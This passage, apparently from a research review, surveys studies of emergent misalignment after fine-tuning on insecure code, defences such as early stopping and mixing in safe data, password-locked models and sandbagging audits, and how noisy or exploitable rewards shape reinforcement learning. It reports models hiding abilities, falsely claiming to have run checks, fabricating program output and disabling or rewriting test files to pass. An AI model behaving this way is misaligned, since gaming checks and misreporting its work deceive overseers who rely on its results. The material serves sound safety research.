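In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They trained each model twice on insecure code, with different random seeds, and compared both versions with a copy trained on secure code. The models completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model scored the completions.

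Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned than their copies trained on secure code in both runs. Three other models were significantly more misaligned in one run, and seven in neither. GPT-4o also showed the effect.

For each affected model, Schreiber and Goldstein then looked for the last saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than the model's secure-code copy. Training lasted about 40 steps of 128 examples each.

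| Model and run | Last step before misalignment | Coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 28 | 87% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all the task after about 1,000 examples, before the misalignment became detectable. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the task performance. Developers who fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service cannot choose an earlier version, so the team lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

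However, finding no significant difference does not prove that a model is safe. With adversarial prompts, the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. The early version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure-code copy.

Early stopping was much less useful for harmful medical advice. All 12 models became more misaligned on the sentence test, on average after learning only 39% of the task. None could keep 90% of its task performance without this side effect. The test includes questions about safety and harm, so it partly measures the behaviour that the examples teach directly. For untruthfulness, a less direct side effect, early stopping worked in four of the six cases tested.

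Larger models and models that started out better aligned deteriorated more when trained on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that fine-tuning erodes existing alignment instead of creating something new. But a model that already scores badly has less room to get worse, which could produce the same pattern.

### Mixing in harmless examples

Another defence is interleaving, which mixes safe examples into the harmful training data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) varied the share of safe data used to train Qwen2.5-7B. With one harmful dataset, raising the share from 1% to 5%, 20% and 50% reduced the rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 12.7% to 4.4%, 3.1% and 0.5%, respectively. But the rate on questions about the subject of the harmful data stayed between 50% and 52%.

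In *ContextLift* (2026), generic safety examples reduced misaligned answers from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%, but many returned after a sentence that hinted at the harmful subject. Using the same safety examples twice did not prevent this any better, so the variety of the examples may matter more than their number.

The type of harmless data matters too. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that examples of a model reporting on itself worked better than ordinary harmless examples on GPT-4.1. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined why earlier studies disagreed, using Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. No single property of the harmless data explained the disagreement, but where the data fell in the model's activations predicted whether it would work. Rewriting the data to fall within the right region substantially reduced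 misalignment.

### What the misalignment scores measure

Much of the disagreement came from how the models were tested. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that the usual test questions are short, and that longer ones substantially changed the measured rates. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the choice of questions also mattered in the original experiment, where the rate was 20% on eight questions selected for showing interesting behaviour but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

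How answers are scored can affect the measured rate of misalignment as much as the training data does. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers with different judge models and rules, such as whether a score exactly on the cut-off counts as misaligned. The measured rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. That 9.2-point spread is slightly larger than the drop in the Qwen2.5-7B experiment when the share of safe data rose from 1% to 5%.

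Harmless but unusual data can also raise the misalignment score. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and another on toilet-themed text. The judge rated 5.88% of the first model's coherent answers as misaligned, and 4.52% of the second's. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison with secure code controls for the general effects of fine-tuning, but secure code may be more familiar to a model than deliberately insecure code.

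*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows how a change in the length of a model's answers can be mistaken for a change in its values. The team trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it did not return after more training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the two sets similar in length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. The 40 examples may mostly have taught the model to write longer answers.

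Rao and colleagues still reproduced emergent misalignment and do not conclude that it is an illusion. Rates of 34–38% are well above the rates Gupta and colleagues found after training on harmless data, though the models and tests differ. But the findings make estimates of the smallest harmful dose unreliable, because a rate of a few per cent could come from the judge, the questions or the unfamiliar data. An experiment on dose needs harmless examples that match the harmful ones in length, format and unfamiliarity.

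### Hidden abilities and single examples

Researchers can measure elicitation more directly by hiding an ability and then trying to restore it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers to prompts without the password.

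A single worked example was often enough to restore most of a hidden ability in programming or mathematics, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution gives more information than a choice between four options and is harder to memorise. If the hidden ability gives the right choice 60% of the time and the weak imitation 30%, one correct choice favours the hidden ability by only 2 to 1, whereas a long working program could favour it by thousands to one.

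Training on examples from one subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. This suggests the examples taught the models to answer well in general. Answers from a weaker model restored only part of the ability, however many were used.

Fine-tuning might only hide an ability superficially, which would make it easy to restore. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the password already in place. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but still only a small number of examples.

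Later work largely confirmed that fine-tuning restores hidden abilities. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, hid abilities with a new method and found that fine-tuning restored them better than prompting or changing activations did. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained models repeatedly on one correct example and restored every locked model's performance on the task shown in the example.

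But models with no deliberately hidden ability sometimes improved too, one by ten percentage points on difficult science questions. Training raised one locked model's score by about 35 points, although its password raised it by only 13. A large improvement from one example therefore does not prove that someone had hidden the ability.

### Telling elicitation from acquisition

Taylor and colleagues' most misleading case was noughts and crosses. After training on one winning game, most models won nearly every time, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could repeat the winning sequence. The example had taught them to win this game, but it may not have taught them how to play in general. To rule out such copying, experimenters have to test models on problems the example does not solve.

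Li and Liu propose checking whether the original model can produce the behaviour within a realistic number of attempts. They call the set of behaviours that pass this test the model's accessible support. Training that makes one of these behaviours more frequent is elicitation, even if it greatly improves the score. Rare behaviours take many attempts to find. For a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million answer at least once, the model needs about three million attempts. A failed search also doesn't prove that the ability is missing, since a password-locked model has abilities that ordinary prompts may never reveal.

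The learning curve can also help show whether training is teaching a skill or eliciting one the model already has. In Donoway and colleagues' theoretical examples, a model learning a skill with many parts goes through a period in which each new example adds more usable information than the last, as it has nearly seen every part. Elicitation can instead deliver most of its benefit at once. But a model that learns a new answer format also improves quickly at first, so they recommend measuring only the answer itself. *Bits That Count* tested this approach on several families of language models and found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach similar performance.

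Another way to test whether a model already has a skill is to limit how much training can change the model. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights achieved up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can store 3.6 bits per weight, so 100 weights could store about 360 bits, far too few for a large body of new facts. If such a small change produces a broad skill, the model probably had most of that skill already.

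Even if a few examples can elicit a behaviour that a model already has, teaching a model a new behaviour may take far more. One example can restore a hidden programming ability, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still resisted relearning biology after training on 305 million tokens of relevant text. If a few examples can teach a behaviour to a model that lacks it, though, they will usually be enough to elicit it from a similar model that already has it, unless earlier training works against the behaviour.

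Eliciting an existing behaviour can still take many examples, though. Large models can easily write a villain's lines on request, but DeepSeek-V3.1's broader misalignment became detectable only after training on about 1,000 examples of insecure code. Those examples were only indirect evidence of malice. The 250 documents in the running example show the false claim itself, so each is much stronger evidence for the habit. In fine-tuning, far fewer than 250 could be enough to elicit the habit if the data contained no truthful reports about checks.

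## Learning from rewards instead of labels

In the running example, the corpus contains 250 documents with false claims no matter how long the model trains on it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples and a grader rewards some of them, so how many examples show a behaviour depends on what the model already does. The grader can't reward a behaviour that the model never tries. When it does reward a behaviour, the model produces that behaviour more often and so earns more rewards for it.

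### How a rewarded behaviour grows

In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and the grader gives each one a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

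Suppose the odds that an assistant's answer falsely claims a check are 1 to 10,000, and that the grader rewards these claims and nothing else. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a simple rule for a version of GRPO that penalises large changes to the model. Each update multiplies an answer's probability by e raised to the power of its advantage times the step size, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the advantage is just the reward minus the average, rewarded and unrewarded answers always differ by 1. With a step size of 0.05, each update therefore multiplies the odds of a false claim by e^0.05, or about 1.05. The number of updates needed to reach even odds is

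ln(10,000)/0.05 ≈ 184

The false claim takes 92 updates to go from 0.01% to 1% of answers, another 92 to reach 50%, and another 92 to reach 99%.

If 30% of the rewards flip at random, false claims receive an average reward of 0.7 and other answers receive 0.3. The gap shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2η = 0.4, where η is the flip rate, so the model takes about 460 updates to reach even odds of making a false claim.

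| Rewards flipped at random | Average gap in reward | Updates to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 184 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 230 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 460 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 1,840 |
| 50% | 0 | Never |

The delay grows as 1/s here, not as 1/s², because the calculation uses average advantages and ignores chance variation.

Chance matters most at the start. With 256 answers per update, only about one in 40 of the first updates would include a false claim. If the model instead made the claim once in a million answers, the chance of it appearing at all in 500 updates would be only 12%.

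Plain GRPO, without the penalty, also learns a behaviour more slowly while it is rare. Rad and colleagues' formula implies that, with the same step size and a perfect grader, the false claim would need about 4,000 updates to make up half of the answers. About 90% of those updates would pass before it made up 1%.

The example also assumes that no other answer earns a reward. If correct answers earn as much as false claims, each update multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. A model that starts with 20% correct answers and 0.01% false claims would end up with about 0.05% false claims. Plain GRPO would leave even fewer, because the rewarded behaviour most common at the start gradually displaces the others. A model is therefore most likely to learn an exploit on questions it cannot answer honestly.

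### Wrong labels in preference data

Preference optimisation is a halfway case. It trains a model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, so the examples do not change during training and the theory of label noise still applies. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, show that in difficult cases the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as

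1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²)

Here γ measures how tightly examples of the same kind cluster in the model's internal representation. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, which would require at least four times as much data as clean labels would. Other work estimates 39%, which would require about 20 times as much.

Researchers tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on datasets about a model's attitudes, with up to half of the labels flipped. The model tolerated more noise when its internal representations of the two kinds of statement were further apart. An instruction-tuned version of Llama separated them better and also tolerated more noise.

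Angluin and Laird's example with two inputs showed that the result cannot hold in general for the average noise rate when some examples are more likely to have a wrong label than others, although Im and Li expect it to.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, grading its answers with preference-trained reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. The chatbot trained with the 85% model had a net advantage of only 4 percentage points over the one trained with the 75% model. The 65% model gave clearly worse results.

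### Random errors in automatic grading

Lv and colleagues also trained the same model on maths problems and reversed the rewards for all answers to a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed. At 50%, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model at maths, failed at a much lower share of reversed questions. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at 30%.

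In programming, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found a lower limit for Qwen3 8B. Training with correct rewards raised its average score from 0.49 to 0.89. Reversing the rewards for up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, but at 40% the score dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

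The two teams' results conflict on whether errors do more harm in individual answers or in whole groups. Lv and colleagues expected errors in individual answers to have little effect on final performance. But when Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of the rewards, performance fell by 3.6 points if the reversals affected individual answers and by 0.9 points if they affected whole groups. The 3.6-point figure comes from only two runs.

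GRPO's arithmetic helps explain this difference. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 deserves a reward and the other 15 don't. With a perfect grader, the good answer has an advantage of 3.9. Reversing all the rewards in a group 30% of the time lowers its average advantage to 1.5, or 0.4 times as much. If each reward instead flips independently 30% of the time, the average is about 0.84, because false rewards for the other answers raise both the group's mean reward and its standard deviation. For rare behaviours, independent errors can therefore slow learning more than the factor of 1 − 2η suggests.

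Rad and colleagues argue that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not the final result, as long as the grader is better than chance. They measure the grader's quality as 1 minus the share of wrong answers it approves minus the share of right answers it rejects. If this value is negative, training makes the model worse.

In practice, training stops after a limited number of updates. When Rad and colleagues trained models to write programs with a grader quality of 0.3, the final score was 14.6–16.0% instead of 20.8%. Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those experiments penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. With such a penalty, even unlimited training may not reach the score that correct rewards would give.

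### Improvement from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards is unexpected because, if rewards are coin tosses, the average advantage of every answer is zero, so a model should learn nothing. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often did not improve with such uninformative rewards.

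Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a safeguard that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to the lower limit of 0.72, but it cannot rise to the upper limit of 1.08 because no probability can exceed 1. Clipping therefore restricts only its decreases, and random rewards make it more likely on balance. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach the limit in both directions, so it has no such advantage. Behaviours that are already common can therefore become more common without any consistent reward. Qwen already tended to reason by writing code without running it, and this habit grew from 65% of answers to over 90%.

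Other papers explain the gain differently. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for only 3.8%. Qwen also did far better without the official chat template, so much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the prompt format.

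*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards can strengthen useful behaviour that a prompt already brings out. One experiment trained an OLMo-2 model on prompts with random tokens in place of the maths questions. The outcome depended strongly on whether the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, although neither version contained an actual problem.

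The cause is still disputed, but each of these explanations depends on something the model could already do. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent maths competition. Random rewards might therefore strengthen an unwanted habit that is already common, but they are unlikely to make a false claim more common if it appears only once in 10,000 answers.

### Mistakes in the answer key

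A mistake in an answer key is more consistent than a random flip, because the same wrong answer earns the reward every time the question comes up. Shao and colleagues reported large gains even from answer keys that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026) checked that dataset in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were correct.

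They removed those answers and trained the same Qwen model on the rest. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with a correct key, about the same as when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Across five tests, the average drop grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was wrong.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It replaced some of the correct answers in the answer key with the model's most common wrong answers. With up to 30% of the key wrong, results in most settings stayed close to those with a correct key, and Qwen models still improved at maths and science with 70% wrong. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a model can improve on its starting point and still do worse than it would with a correct key.

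A wrong label can lead to a reward only if the model sometimes gives that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) therefore divides wrong labels into active and inactive ones. A wrong label of 412 is inactive if the model only ever answers 7 or 9, because every answer then earns zero reward and the question has no effect on training.

A wrong answer key often gives the right reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used the model's own majority answer as the key. At the start, only 37% of these keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers did not match the wrong key. This protection can disappear as the model settles on the majority answers. In another such experiment, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 updates, while the average reward kept rising.

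### Errors that favour one exploit

A reward error that always favours the same exploit is itself a consistent signal. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that approved any answer that was correct or contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. The model began its answers with "Certainly" and mostly still worked out the sum, but a correct result no longer earned any extra reward.

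When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model wrote Python-like code and then made up its output, much like the assistant in the running example, which claims to have run a check.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with many three-token phrases. Common phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers caused accuracy to collapse. Less common phrases of this kind became even rarer, although the checker approved every answer that contained them. Correct answers earned the same reward and made up about 20% of answers at the start, so they may have become dominant before these phrases could spread.

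The checker's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. With a checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low, accuracy levelled off. A checker that accepted such answers on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors but gave worse results, because all its errors pushed the model in the same direction. Rejecting correct answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. When a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums.

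Whether a model finds an exploit depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi report that training with one language-model judge collapsed in five of ten otherwise identical runs, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. In another experiment, researchers built eight biases into judges. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 updates, but never the other two.

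### When only some tasks can be exploited

Many exploits work on only some tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for programming tasks whose tests accept an incorrect solution. An automated attacker found such a solution for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified and at least 25% in R2E-Gym.

If an exploit works on 28.5% of tasks and the model can't tell which ones, its average reward is 0.285. The exploit will spread only while honest attempts average less than that. Honest accuracy could rise well above 50%, which may explain why a word that triggered Egashira and colleagues' checker only half the time did not spread.

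If the model can recognise the exploitable tasks, it can learn to use the exploit only where it works, so the overall share of such tasks matters much less. If the exploit spreads in proportion to how often these tasks come up, the 184 updates in the earlier example become about 650.

Errors in real tests may not give a model an exploit that works across tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the usual tests for a set of basic Python problems accepted 15.3% of the original model's programs that stricter tests rejected. About half of those programs were actually wrong. The share of these false approvals did not grow over 800 training updates. The wrongly rewarded programs came mostly from a predictable group of tasks, and a bug that gets past the tests for one task probably doesn't help with others.

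An exploit that works on every task is more dangerous than one that works on only some. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) had models solve number puzzles in a program and let them rewrite its test file. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

The team then fine-tuned the other six models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, but about 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, passed by cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six reached cheating rates of 80–90%, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

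The examples also influenced how the models cheated. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B nearly always disabled the check in the test file, which was one of o4-mini's tricks. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without examples, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues also ran a test with 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% involved cheating. Models generally began to cheat earlier when the share was higher. The team concludes that the share matters, in contrast to the nearly constant number that Souly and colleagues found. This test alone does not establish that, because the number of cheating solutions rose with the share, from 100 to 400.

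Comparing two of the team's experiments gives better evidence. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on nearly 190 cheating solutions among 15,599, but about 80% of the time after training on 100 among 2,000. The experiments may have differed in other ways, such as the amount of training. But a larger effect from fewer cheating solutions makes sense if honest solutions to the same puzzles compete with them.
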